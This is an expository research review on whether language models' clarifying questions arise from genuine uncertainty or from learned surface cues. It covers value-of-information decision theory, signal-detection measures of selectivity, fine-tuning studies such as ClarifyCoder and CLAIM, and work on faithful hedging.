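# Do Language Models Ask Clarifying Questions Because They Are Uncertain, or From a Learned Surface Pattern?

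## What does it mean for a clarifying question to come from uncertainty?

A clarifying question is one that a language model asks about what the user wants before it answers or acts. A chatbot may ask which of two films a user has in mind, a shopping assistant may ask for a size, and an agent (a language model that carries out tasks with software tools) may ask which folder to delete. Users and developers tend to read such a question as a sign that the model lacks information and is trying to get it. But language models learn from large amounts of text what tends to follow what, so a model may ask a question simply because questions followed similar requests in training.

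*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) discusses the ambiguous query "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" Edmund Gwenn played the part in the 1947 film and Richard Attenborough in the 1994 remake. Suppose a model replies by asking which version the user means. Two explanations predict this reply equally well. The model may ask because its probability is divided between the two films and no single answer stands out. Or its training data may have held many short questions about a title with no year, often followed by a request to name the version, and the model now produces the same continuation whatever its probabilities over the two films.

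In uncertainty-driven asking, the model asks because it is uncertain about what to do, and its asking changes when that uncertainty changes. In surface-pattern asking, the model responds to features of the wording or format that went with questions in training, regardless of how uncertain it is. Such a feature, for example a short prompt or a vague pronoun, is called a cue. Cues correlate with missing information but are distinct from it. The difference between the two kinds of asking shows when a cue and missing information don't occur together, for instance when a long and careful request leaves out the one fact that decides what to do.

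"Uncertainty" here means how a model's probability is spread over readings, answers or actions, and how that spread affects its behaviour. None of the tests depends on whether a language model experiences doubt.

### Which gaps a question can fill

A request is ambiguous when it can be read in more than one way, like the query about Santa. It is underspecified when it has one reading but lacks information the model needs to carry it out. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the example "book a flight to London", which is clear enough in meaning but omits the budget, the preferred departure time and the user's tolerance for layovers. In both cases the user has the missing information, and the model can get it by asking.

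Not knowing the answer is different from not knowing what the user means. A model may understand that the user means the 1947 film and still not know the cast. Asking the user will not help, because the user does not know either. The model can look up the answer or abstain, meaning decline to give a definite answer. Ignorance and ambiguity can both lower a model's confidence in its reply, so a correlation between clarifying questions and low confidence does not show which of the two lowered it. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore treats recognizing an underspecified goal as a separate task from an agent's scoring of its own reliability.

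Sometimes an agent may be able to get missing information either by asking the user or by searching for it. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that is making a purchase for a manager and lacks a specification, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. The manager knows it, but earlier orders may contain it too. In the paper's model, the specification is in the records with probability p, and if it is there, each search finds it with probability α. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is pα(1 − α)^k / [1 − p + p(1 − α)^k]. If p and α are both one half, that chance falls from 0.25 at first to about 0.17 after one failure and 0.10 after two, so asking becomes more attractive as searches fail. The paper also shows that an agent with other work to do can do better by asking early, because the person can answer while the work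 continues. It may therefore be right for one agent to ask and another not to, even if they are equally uncertain.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as asking. *AM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of agents on underspecified tasks, counts a run only if the agent explicitly asks the user for information, scope, constraints, approval or permission that the task requires. It excludes private reasoning, rhetorical questions, expressions of uncertainty without a request, and mere failure to produce output. This category is wider than clarification in the strict sense, because an agent may know exactly what the user wants and still need approval or permission to do it. A model can also write a question without giving the user a chance to answer. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) reports a failure in which a model wrote a question and then a plausible answer to it in the same turn.

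### Four marks of uncertainty-driven asking

Much of how a model responds to unclear requests comes from training after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses, so if the examples answer certain requests with a question, it learns to do the same. In reinforcement learning, the model's responses are scored by a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. (Some common rewards discourage questions altogether.) Neither procedure determines why the model asks a question. Imitation teaches it the words of the person who wrote the example but not the doubt that led them to write it, and a model can get the same reward through different internal processes. Finding the reason therefore requires tests of the model's behaviour or internal activity in which uncertainty and a learned surface pattern would produce different results.

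Uncertainty-driven asking has four marks that researchers can test:

- It rises with the model's own uncertainty. A request that divides a small model's probability among several readings may be plain to a larger one, and then only the small model should ask.
- It follows the missing information when the wording changes. The tool for this is the minimal pair, two requests that differ in one respect only. Adding "the 1947 film" to the query about Santa should remove the question, while rewriting the query at twice the length without a year should leave it in place.
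- It aims at what would alter the action. A model that needs to know which film the user means gains nothing by asking whether the user likes old films.
- The model uses the answer. In an answer-swap test, a researcher replies "1947" in one run and "1994" in another and checks that the output changes from Gwenn to Attenborough.

A model can show some of these marks without the others. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026), models had to work out which object a description referred to and could ask for clarification. They had been slightly less confident on the items where they asked, as uncertainty-driven asking requires, but their performance did not improve when people answered the questions. Conversely, a model that reacts to a cue can ask for no good reason and then use the answer properly.

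Uncertainty and surface patterns can also both influence whether a model asks, and this is probably common. For example, a vague pronoun might make a model ask more often at every level of uncertainty, while the model also asks more often as its uncertainty increases. For such a model, it is more useful to estimate how much each factor contributes than to give a yes-or-no answer, which would be misleading.

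### When a question is worth its cost

Even an agent whose questions come entirely from uncertainty should not ask every time it is uncertain, and decision theory gives a standard for when it should. Suppose a request has two readings, with probabilities p and 1 − p, where p is at least one half. Acting on the correct reading has a value of 1, and acting on the wrong one has a value of 0. Asking subtracts c for the user's time and patience, and the user always answers correctly. Acting on the likelier reading without asking has an expected value of p, while asking first gives 1 − c, so asking is better when c is less than 1 − p.

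Asking is worthwhile if its penalty is below 0.3 when p = 0.7, or below 0.05 when p = 0.95. With a penalty of 0.1, asking scores 0.9 in both cases, which is better than the 0.7 from guessing at p = 0.7 but worse than the 0.95 from guessing at p = 0.95. An agent that doesn't ask at p = 0.95 may well have recognized the second reading but judged it too unlikely to be worth the user's time.

Dong and colleagues state the rule in general form. Let b(θ) be the probability that the agent gives to each possible intention θ of the user, and U(θ, a) the worth of action a if θ is what the user wants. Acting now is worth

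V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) U(θ, a).

For each candidate question, the agent works out how each possible answer would change its belief and finds the value of the best action under each changed belief. It then averages these values, weighted by the probability of each answer. The value of information is this average minus V(b). The agent subtracts the penalty for asking each question from that question's value of information, and asks the question with the highest result if that result is above zero. In the two-reading example, V(b) is p and the average after an answer is 1, so the value of information is 1 − p.

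The stakes affect the value of information through U. Dong and colleagues had models play a guessing game in two versions, one where a correct animal was worth 1 and one where a correct medical diagnosis was worth 10. In the example with p = 0.95, raising the value of a correct answer from 1 to 10 raises the value of information from 0.05 to 0.5. A question with a cost of 0.1 is then worth asking, even though the agent's uncertainty hasn't changed. Asking whenever confidence falls below a fixed threshold is therefore a poor general rule. In tests with two 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the value-of-information method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and question cost. On the mixed-stakes game with a question cost of 0.01, it scored 14.14 points, against 11.49 for the best-tuned confidence threshold.

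Belief entropy measures the uncertainty alone. It expresses in bits how widely probability spreads over the readings, and for two readings it is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is at its maximum of 1 bit for an even split, 0.88 bits at p = 0.7 and 0.29 bits at p = 0.95. Obtaining such probabilities from a real model is a separate problem. In these examples entropy and the value of information fall together, but they don't always. Suppose a user asks an agent to reorder "the blue mug" when there are two blue mugs on the table, both the same product. If the agent gives each mug a probability of one half, entropy is at its maximum, but the value of information is zero because either answer leads to the same purchase.

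Such cases turn up in *EgoUseBench* (2026), which tests agents that see first-person images of a user's surroundings and select items on websites. Under its coding scheme, an ambiguity counts as resolved without a question if the same item satisfies all plausible interpretations. In the successful runs reviewed, 20 of 23 successes by an agent labelled Terra and 18 of 21 by Gemini came while at least two interpretations still required different choices. These agents picked the right item by luck, without the information that would have identified it, so a correct final action is weak evidence that an agent had resolved its uncertainty.

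Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also show that, before subtracting any penalty for asking, information never has negative value for an agent that chooses the best available action after each answer. This is because V(b) is a maximum of functions that are linear in b, and so is convex, while the beliefs after the possible answers average out to the belief before the question. The value is zero for an agent that takes the same action whatever it hears. Such an agent incurs the penalty for asking with no possible benefit, which is why use of the answer is one of the marks.

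### Assistance games: uncertainty about the goal

The calculation so far assumes that the agent is uncertain about what the user wants. An assistance game builds that uncertainty into the task. A human and an assistant act in a shared environment and receive the same reward, but at the start only the human knows what the reward depends on. The assistant needs no separate reward for asking questions, because learning about the goal increases the shared reward to the extent that it improves later actions.

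*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein et al., 2025) showed that such games can be solved at a realistic size. Its assistant helps a person build a house in a Minecraft-based environment without seeing the plan. There are more than 10^400 possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier work. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm failed and ended up building almost nothing. The assistant had to learn to predict the goal and to act on its predictions at the same time, from a very noisy reward. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts which block belongs at each location and what the human will do next, and a search procedure uses those predictions to plan.

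Working with a simulated human, the trained assistant built about 27% of the structure and reduced the human's building actions from 200 to 158. Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for an expert human. They were struck by how it learned from corrections. After a person broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed the others. This resembles using the answer to a question, but the assistant never asked anything in words because it could only move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues propose clarifying questions from language models trained this way as future work.

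REVOIR, the method of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, applies the idea to conversation without further training. In its question-answering version, a language model proposes five hypotheses about what the user means and scores how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR turns these scores into probabilities. The model then drafts five candidate questions, simulates how a user with each intention would reply, and estimates how good the final answer would be after each reply. REVOIR asks a question only if the value of asking, minus the user's effort to read it and reply, exceeds the value of answering immediately.

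To isolate what the value of information adds, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a version of REVOIR that tries to reduce entropy without regard to the quality of the answer. They ran both versions with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on ambiguous factual questions. REVOIR reached its best correctness score, 0.55, with about 5.6 questions per conversation, while the entropy-reducing version asked up to nine and stayed below 0.54. The difference in correctness is small, but the difference in questions fits the theory's prediction that reducing uncertainty stops helping once it no longer changes the answer. When users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, REVOIR's questions fell from 1.94 to 1.00 per conversation at the same word limit, since answering first and accepting a correction was often more efficient. The other methods asked more questions. In household cooking tasks, REVOIR satisfied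 56 to 59% of users' hidden preferences with about a fifth as many questions as a model fine-tuned to clarify, which satisfied 44%.

REVOIR's questions come from uncertainty by design, so they show what the marks look like when the cause is known. They do not show why an ordinary model asks, because REVOIR prompts the model for its beliefs and then applies a rule from outside it. The same models asked very few clarifying questions when they reasoned in the usual way. The users were also simulated, although they agreed with human annotators on whether an answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 conversations.

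Another model in the study, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, answered the query about Santa by listing four screen versions with an actor for each. Covering every reading is sometimes the best response to ambiguity, though it makes the answer longer. A model that asks no questions may therefore still be uncertain.

### How people weigh uncertainty against cost

*Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) measured how people make the same choice. In its first experiment, 125 participants read short scenes. In one, a customer enters a bar and asks what drinks there are. The respondent could list all the drinks, list only one category (such as soft drinks), or ask what the customer wanted. The scene either made the customer's preference nearly certain or left the possible preferences about equally likely, and the bar had either four drinks or eight.

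With eight drinks, participants asked more often when the preference was uncertain. With four, uncertainty made no credible difference to how often they asked, and unsure participants tended to list everything. Tsvilodub and colleagues explain this pattern by expected regret, which is how much an agent expects to lose by acting now rather than with full information. It equals the value of a question that removes all uncertainty. Let ε be the probability of the less likely preference and δ the penalty for listing every drink. Naming only the likelier category has an expected regret of ε and listing everything has a regret of δ, so the regret of the best available action is the smaller of the two. With their fitted values, this is 0.32 for a long menu with high uncertainty and 0.17 for a long menu with low uncertainty. For a short menu it is 0.11 at both levels of uncertainty, because the penalty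 for listing four drinks is small.

The second experiment, with 120 participants, replaced questions with instructions. In one scene, a friend asks for a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. In scenes with more serious consequences, a mistake might mean breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Participants rated how likely they were to take each action, on a scale from 0 to 100. The rating for asking a clarifying question rose by about 20 points when there were two options instead of one, and stayed the same with three. The rating for acting directly fell by about 26 points with the second option and about 8 more with the third. When mistakes were more serious, the rating for asking was about 4 points higher and the rating for acting was about 7 points lower.

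Few dispute that people are sensitive to uncertainty, yet in these results some doubt made them more likely to ask and additional doubt had almost no further effect. A model whose questions stop increasing beyond some level of entropy may therefore still be asking from uncertainty. People also showed surface effects. When they could not tell which category the customer wanted, they favoured the one the scene had mentioned last, which the regret model could not explain. The evidence is limited to choices and ratings for written scenes, and the levelling-off was clear mainly for questions about which object the speaker meant.

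### Selectivity and the asking threshold

Suppose that after some change in training a model asks far more often. It may have become better at recognising requests that need a question, or it may ask more readily about everything. Signal-detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, distinguishes the two. A hit is a question where one was needed, and a false alarm is a question where none was. Selectivity is then

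d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a rate into standard deviations of a normal distribution, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The criterion, which is minus one half of the sum of the same two terms, locates the asking threshold, meaning how much apparent need it takes before the model asks. A higher criterion means a more reluctant model.

The table applies these formulas to three invented models. The last column gives F1, a common benchmark score that combines precision and recall, on a test where half of the requests need a clarifying question.

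| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Criterion | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.1 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Eager | 0.90 | 0.57 | 1.1 | −0.73 | 0.73 |
| Indiscriminate | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.25 | −1.16 | 0.65 |

If training turns the reserved model into the eager one, only the threshold has changed. The model separates the two kinds of request as well as before but asks on weaker signs of need. If training turns it into the indiscriminate one, it has lost its selectivity. F1 barely reflects this loss, and a model that asked about every request would score 0.67. The rate of asking on unclear requests is also a poor guide, since it is 0.90 for two models that otherwise have little in common. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to clarify, reports the same problem with real methods. Some asked about vague instructions at similar rates but differed substantially in how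 accurately they judged whether a question was needed. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* uses a simpler measure of selectivity, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. This is only 0.05 for the indiscriminate model, but it is 0.40 for the reserved model and 0.33 for the eager one, which are equally selective, so it also depends partly on the threshold.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied this analysis to decisions about when to act. On a test of tool use, gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool and Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, yet their balanced accuracy was nearly the same, at 0.65 and 0.64. The team then moved the threshold by steering, which means changing a model's activations during a run, and trained four models to imitate their own steered versions. The shift carried over to QuestBench, which tests whether a model can tell if it has enough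 information to solve a problem or needs to ask. All four models became more likely to choose solving over asking, but their ability to tell the two kinds of problem apart stayed the same. However, QuestBench takes yes-or-no answers, and on such tests models trained only to favour "Yes" shifted as far or further, so part of what looks like a threshold can be a preference for a word.

Both quantities can also change together. *AgentAbstain* (2026) measures whether agents hold back from tasks they should not carry out, whether or not they ask a question. GPT-5.5 was better than GPT-5.4 at separating these tasks from those it should carry out (d′ rose from 1.37 to 1.78), and it was also less biased towards holding back (the criterion moved from 0.13 to 0.47).

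The formula for d′ assumes that evidence of need varies as much among requests that call for a question as among those that do not. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) gives a corrected measure for cases where the spreads differ. If the spread among requests that need no question were 0.8 times the spread among those that do, the reserved and eager models would no longer tie. The reserved model would have a corrected value of about 1.15, and the eager model about 0.94. This is a reason to be cautious about small differences in d′ between models with very different thresholds.

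A high d′ also doesn't show why a model asks clarifying questions. d′ compares the model's questions with the labels that the test's makers gave each request, and its formula doesn't include the model's own uncertainty. If every unclear request in a test is short and every clear one is long, a model that relies only on length will get an excellent score.

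## How can a model learn to ask without being uncertain?

In supervised fine-tuning, a teacher, either a human annotator or a stronger language model, decides which requests get a clarifying question. The model in training (the student) learns to reproduce the decision from the request alone. For a request x and a target response y, training reduces the loss

L = −Σ log P(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1}),

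where y_t is the t-th token, a word or part of a word. The loss is small when the student gives the teacher's words a high probability. The student's uncertainty about what the user wants does not appear in the formula. If the teacher asked because the teacher was unsure, the label records the teacher's uncertainty, and the student can lower its loss through any feature of the request that goes with that label.

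### Three requests and two rules

The table shows three invented training examples. The middle columns give the probability that the teacher and the student each assign to the most likely reading.

| Request | Words | Teacher | Student | Target response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who won the final? | 4 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Question |
| Who won the men's singles final at Wimbledon in 2019? | 10 | 0.99 | 0.99 | Answer |
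| What is the capital of Georgia? | 6 | 0.55 | 0.97 | Question |

The teacher is uncertain whether "Georgia" means the country or the US state. The student was trained mostly on American text and puts nearly all its probability on the state, but its target output is still a clarifying question.

Suppose the student gives a probability of 0.95 to the response its rule selects. The rule "ask if the request has fewer than eight words" fits all three targets, and its total loss on the choice between asking and answering is 0.15. The rule "ask if no reading reaches 0.8" fits the first two but fails on Georgia, so its total loss is 3.10. Training therefore pushes the student towards the length rule, and it learns to ask whether the user means the country or the state even when it is not uncertain. The opposite mismatch teaches the student to guess when it should ask. This happens when the teacher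 recognises an abbreviation that the student does not, so the target is a direct answer.

In a large training set, neither rule would fit perfectly. If length matched the label on 90% of requests and the student's own uncertainty matched it on 80%, the lowest average loss would be about 0.33 using length alone and 0.50 using uncertainty alone. A student that used both could do better if the two rules failed on different requests. Imitation may therefore produce a student that asks partly because of length and partly because it is uncertain.

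### Questions about damaged programming problems

In *ClarifyCoder*, Wu, Khaku and colleagues (2025) taught DeepSeek Coder, a 7-billion-parameter programming model, to ask about faulty specifications. They had Google's Gemini rewrite 10,000 programming problems to make them ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. They then gave Gemini both the original and altered versions and told it to write clarifying questions as if it had seen only the altered one. This produced 29,896 examples.

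Even the teacher in this pipeline did not need to be uncertain, because it could compare the two versions, whereas the student never sees the original. If the rewriting worked, the labels mark real gaps, and a student could learn to detect them, but it could also learn to detect traces left by the rewriting. One test problem describes a function that returns True "if there are two distinct elements in the list that" and ends mid-sentence. The original DeepSeek Coder wrote code to find duplicates, while the fine-tuned model replied that the description seemed incomplete and asked for the rest. The question is sensible, but the model could have asked it either because it detected the missing information or because it had learned to respond to unfinished sentences.

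The next table compares DeepSeek Coder with the fine-tuned version that asked most often, on a benchmark of damaged problems. "Solved" means the code passed every test on the first attempt, after the model received answers to any questions it asked.

| Damage | Asked, before | Asked, after | Solved, before | Solved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 15% | 63% | 48% | 24% |
| Inconsistent | 2% | 49% | 67% | 36% |
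| Incomplete | 51% | 76% | 32% | 32% |
| All, including combinations | 24% | 64% | 42% | 29% |

After training, the model asked far more questions and solved fewer problems. A judge model rated about 88% of its questions as good before training and about 82% after. The original model asked almost no questions on the inconsistent problems and solved 67% of them, not far below its 74% on the undamaged versions. After training, it asked questions on about half of the inconsistent problems, and its success rate on them nearly halved. This looks like the Georgia example, in which the student learns to ask about a request it could already interpret.

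The drop may have other causes. The clarification examples ended with the question, so the model got no practice in writing code from the reply. Memorisation may also have helped models guess the undamaged problem. Wu and colleagues suspect this of CodeQwen1.5 Chat, which never asked and still solved the most problems (48%). Some of the original model's successes may have been lucky guesses.

The mix of training data affected how often the model asked. When one fifth of the examples were clarification examples, it asked questions on about 43% of the damaged problems. When all of them were, a comparable version asked on about 57%, though it had also seen many more clarification examples. Wu and colleagues do not report how often the model asked about undamaged problems, so we cannot calculate d′ or tell whether the model became more selective or only had a lower threshold for asking. The model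 that asked most still solved 75% of the undamaged problems, so it had probably not begun to ask about everything.

### Labels from five models that disagree

A label can reflect uncertainty more closely than this. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) has five different language models answer each query once, groups the answers by meaning and calculates the entropy over the groups. It uses natural logarithms and a threshold of 0.45, so a four-to-one split, which has an entropy of 0.50, is enough to mark a query as unclear. Another model judges from the wording whether the query lacks essential information. If the two results conflict, as they did for 52% of the 10,000 training queries, a further model call decides.

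For a query that needs a clarifying question, the pipeline generates three candidate questions with simulated replies, has the five models answer again, and keeps the question that lowers the entropy most. The student, Llama-3.1-8B, first learns to imitate the resulting examples, then goes through reinforcement learning that rewards agreement with the same labels.

Llama-3.1-8B is not one of the five models, so the entropy does not measure its uncertainty. It may not measure any single model's uncertainty either. If three models are certain that Georgia means the state and two are certain that it means the country, the entropy is 0.67 and the query counts as unclear. Disagreement can also come from ignorance, as when five models give five wrong dates for an obscure battle, and the pipeline relies on its judges to detect this.

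Yang and colleagues checked whether repeated samples from one model could replace the five models. On IN3, a benchmark of vague task instructions, repeated sampling marked 34% of queries as unclear, while the five models marked 73%. On CLAMBER, a general test of ambiguity, the figures were 31% and 61%. One model's answers often kept the same meaning even when the sampling allowed more variation. This is a good reason to use several models to find ambiguous queries, and on both benchmarks human labels mark more queries as needing a question than the single model's samples do. But many of the five models' labels probably train a student to ask about queries on which its own answers would agree. The comparison does not show how often this happened with Llama-3.1-8B itself.

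The team also trained students on parts of the pipeline. The table gives the students' accuracy (%) at deciding whether a query needs a clarifying question. The last row follows from the share of queries in each test that need one.

| Student | ClariLM-test | IN3 | CLAMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no added training | 61.4 | 78.7 | 54.9 |
| Entropy labels only | 74.6 | 79.6 | 48.6 |
| Labels from the wording judge only | 73.4 | 76.9 | 51.4 |
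| Full labels | 79.6 | 85.2 | 62.0 |
| Full labels and reinforcement learning | 81.9 | 87.0 | 65.2 |
| Asking about every query | 61.9 | 88.0 | 50.0 |

The full labels gave better results than either part. On CLAMBER, students trained on one signal did worse than the untrained model and no better than chance. IN3 is a weak test of selectivity, because a model that asked about every query would outscore every student in the table. ClariLM-test, a synthetic benchmark, gives the clearest evidence that the students learned to ask selectively.

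Selecting the training questions by entropy reduction also mattered. Without this selection, the share of the student's questions that addressed the right gap fell from 55% to 43% on ClariLM-test, while its accuracy about when to ask fell by only two points. A student can apparently learn when to ask and what to ask from different parts of the data. None of the ablations used the student's own entropy as the label, so they cannot show whether the student had come to rely on that entropy.

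### Why imitation might still produce uncertainty-driven asking

The argument from borrowed labels shows that a student can learn to ask from surface patterns, but not that students actually do. To predict text, a model must already assign probabilities to possible continuations, so its activations may carry information about its uncertainty before fine-tuning. Unclear requests can be worded in countless ways, so a student that relied on surface cues would need to learn many of them, while its own uncertainty is a single quantity that could cover most cases. If teacher and student have learned from similar text, they will often be unsure about the same requests, and the student's own uncertainty may then be the easiest predictor of the label. Fine-tuning would only have to connect that uncertainty to asking.

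ClarifyCoder's results are compatible with this. DeepSeek Coder asked most about incomplete problems and least about inconsistent ones, both before and after training, which could mean that training strengthened an existing tendency. But incomplete problems may also have the most obvious surface signs, such as a sentence that breaks off, and that would produce the same order.

A researcher could distinguish the two explanations by testing requests on which teacher and student differ. One way is to train two students with different background knowledge on identical labels. If uncertainty drives their questions, each student should ask more about the requests it is itself uncertain about. If they have learned a shared surface pattern, they should ask about the same requests. The researcher could also change one student's knowledge after training, such as by teaching it that staff at a company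 use "the tracker" for one particular spreadsheet. If uncertainty drives its questions, the student should then stop asking for clarification when told to update the tracker, even though the wording of the request is the same.

Another experiment would train one copy of a model on a teacher's decisions and another on labels based on its own sampled answers. ClarifyCoder and CLAIM do not make this comparison, but research on hedging comes close.

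### Hedging words as a parallel

People write "probably" or "I think" when they are unsure, and a model can learn where these hedges usually appear without using them to report its own confidence. Hedging is easier to study than asking clarifying questions, because researchers can compare how strongly the model words an answer with how consistently it gives the same answer.

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, did this for 16 models on 10 datasets. For each statement A in a response, conf(A) is the share of 20 further responses that agree with it, and dec(A) is a judge model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how decisive the wording sounds. The faithfulness of the response is

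F = 1 − average of |dec(A) − conf(A)|.

The team averaged F over ten equally wide bands of confidence. If a model always sounds certain, its F equals its confidence, so its average F over the bands is about 0.5.

When not told to express uncertainty, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54, and they often sounded certain even when their sampled answers disagreed. With the best of several simple instructions for each dataset, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62. The models hedged more when told to, but their hedging only loosely matched their measured confidence.

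Liu and colleagues got better results with prompts that described the model as good at monitoring its own confidence and added examples of hedging. These prompts raised GPT-4o-mini's score on PopQA, a set of factual questions, from 0.57 to 0.75. The researchers consider the description of self-monitoring crucial, but prompts with only the advice on hedging reached 0.69, about two thirds of the gain.

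Training can tie a model's hedges to its measured uncertainty. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) describe one such method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*. They had a model answer each of 5,654 PopQA questions ten times, measured how much each answer agreed with the others, and added a matching hedge, from "impossible" through "possible" and "likely" to "certain". They then fine-tuned the same model on its own hedged answers.

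Tuning raised the faithfulness of three models from about 0.52 to between 0.71 and 0.79 when the hedge was part of the sentence, while asking the untuned models to express uncertainty raised it only to between 0.55 and 0.59. One of the tuned models also scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two other sets of factual questions, and its accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. A different set of hedging words worked equally well. The question alone did not determine the hedge, since hedges varied among answers to the same question. In one example, the tuned model called it "very likely" that Woody Allen directed the film *Anything Else* and "almost impossible" that a less plausible candidate had.

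This supports the view that the source of the labels matters, but the parallel has limits. An unfamiliar name may predict inconsistent answers, so a model could learn to hedge around unfamiliar names without drawing directly on its uncertainty. Answers can also be inconsistent because the model doesn't know the answer or because the request is ambiguous, a difference that matters for asking but not for hedging. To apply the method to asking, researchers would need to measure how the student model distributes probability across interpretations of the request.

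Later models' wording still does not fully match their confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports scores of 0.5 to 0.7 for current leading models on the same measure. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) used a revised measure and found 0.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.61 for GPT-5, even with MetaFaith prompts. They cite *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) as part of the evidence that the problem remains hard for frontier models. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also uses the revised measure, because reasoning models' confidence often falls in a narrow range and leaves many of the fixed bands empty.

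Liu and colleagues also tested Faithful Uncertainty Tuning on ten datasets and concluded that it helped mainly on question answering similar to its training data. Their results are more mixed, since Qwen3-8B gained only 0.04 on PopQA, which it was trained on, but 0.20 on a hallucination detection test.

Another experiment in the same paper gives a stronger reason to be cautious about labels from the student's own uncertainty. The team used reinforcement learning on PopQA to make Qwen3-8B's stated confidence scores match the consistency of its answers. The trained model scored 0.75 on PopQA but only 0.20 on hallucination detection, and it averaged 0.51 over the ten datasets, slightly below the original model's 0.54. The average rose to 0.83 when training gave extra weight to good responses whose faithfulness the model had predicted accurately.

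## Do models ask more when they are uncertain?

The first mark of uncertainty-driven asking is that models ask more when they are more uncertain. To test for it, researchers need a measure of uncertainty that doesn't depend on whether the model asks. Otherwise the questions themselves would count as evidence of uncertainty, and every model that asks would pass.

### Measuring uncertainty apart from the questions

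The simplest way to measure confidence is to require the model to answer, sample several answers, and check how often they agree, as in the studies of hedging. This works with any model, including commercial ones that hide their internal probabilities, but it is coarse. If a model gives its most likely answer a probability of 0.8, five samples will all match about a third of the time, making the model look certain.

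A researcher can also calculate the entropy over groups of answers, as Yang and colleagues did, but with all the samples coming from the model under test. Ignorance raises this entropy as well as ambiguity. Let R be the reading the user intends and Y the model's answer. The entropy over answers then has two parts:

H(Y) = I(Y; R) + H(Y | R).

H(Y | R) is the average entropy that remains once the model knows the reading, so it reflects ignorance of the answer. The mutual information, I(Y; R), is the part that disappears when the model learns the reading, and a clarifying question about the reading can remove only this part. The table gives three invented cases, in bits.

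| Case | Entropy over readings | Entropy over answers | Part a question can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santa query, model knows both casts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Date of an obscure battle, model wavers between two dates | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "The blue mug", two identical mugs | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Repeated sampling measures the entropy over answers, which is the same for the Santa query and the battle. It can also miss an ambiguity. If every sampled answer refers to the 1947 film, the entropy is zero, even if the model can name the 1994 cast when given the year. The entropy is also zero if every reply names both actors, because the replies all mean the same thing.

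*Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) proposed measuring uncertainty about the user's intention instead. Its method, INTENT-SIM, simulates several exchanges between a user and an assistant and estimates the entropy of the simulated users' intentions. Someone who asks who wins at the end of "Friday Night Lights" could mean the film, the book or the television series. If nearly all the simulated users mean the series, the entropy is low and the assistant can answer without asking.

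Zhang and Choi tested how well each measure selected requests to ask about when the number of questions was limited. When a system could ask about only 10% of examples, selecting them with INTENT-SIM improved its results twice as much as selecting them at random. INTENT-SIM was the best of the measures they compared in four of six combinations of model and task. However, it depends on how realistic the simulated users are, and entropy over intentions is high even for the two identical mugs. The readings a model produces in a simulation may also differ from those that influence its ordinary replies.

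### Which readings matter to a particular model

Whether a request is ambiguous can depend on the model. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" as an example. The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film, but a model that knows only the 2016 cast can give only one correct answer. The paper defines a request's world ambiguity as the number of correct answers it has, and its model ambiguity as the number of those answers that a given model can produce. Readings with the same answer count once, so the example of the identical mugs is not ambiguous by this definition.

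The CIRCLECLAR method estimates model ambiguity by first having the model list all plausible answers several times. For each candidate answer, the model rewrites the request so that only that answer would be correct, for example by specifying the 1967 animated film. The model then answers the rewritten request several times, and the candidate is kept if the model gives that answer often enough. The model should abstain if no candidates remain, answer if one remains, and ask a clarifying question if two or more remain.

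Tang and colleagues tested this on four models, including GPT-5.5. The number of surviving answers detected model ambiguity better overall than the alternatives, and most of the older measures, including INTENT-SIM, did little better than chance. A study that uses an unsuitable measure could therefore miss a real link between uncertainty and asking. The comparison may favour CIRCLECLAR, because the reference labels also depended on whether the model recovered an answer from a clarified question.

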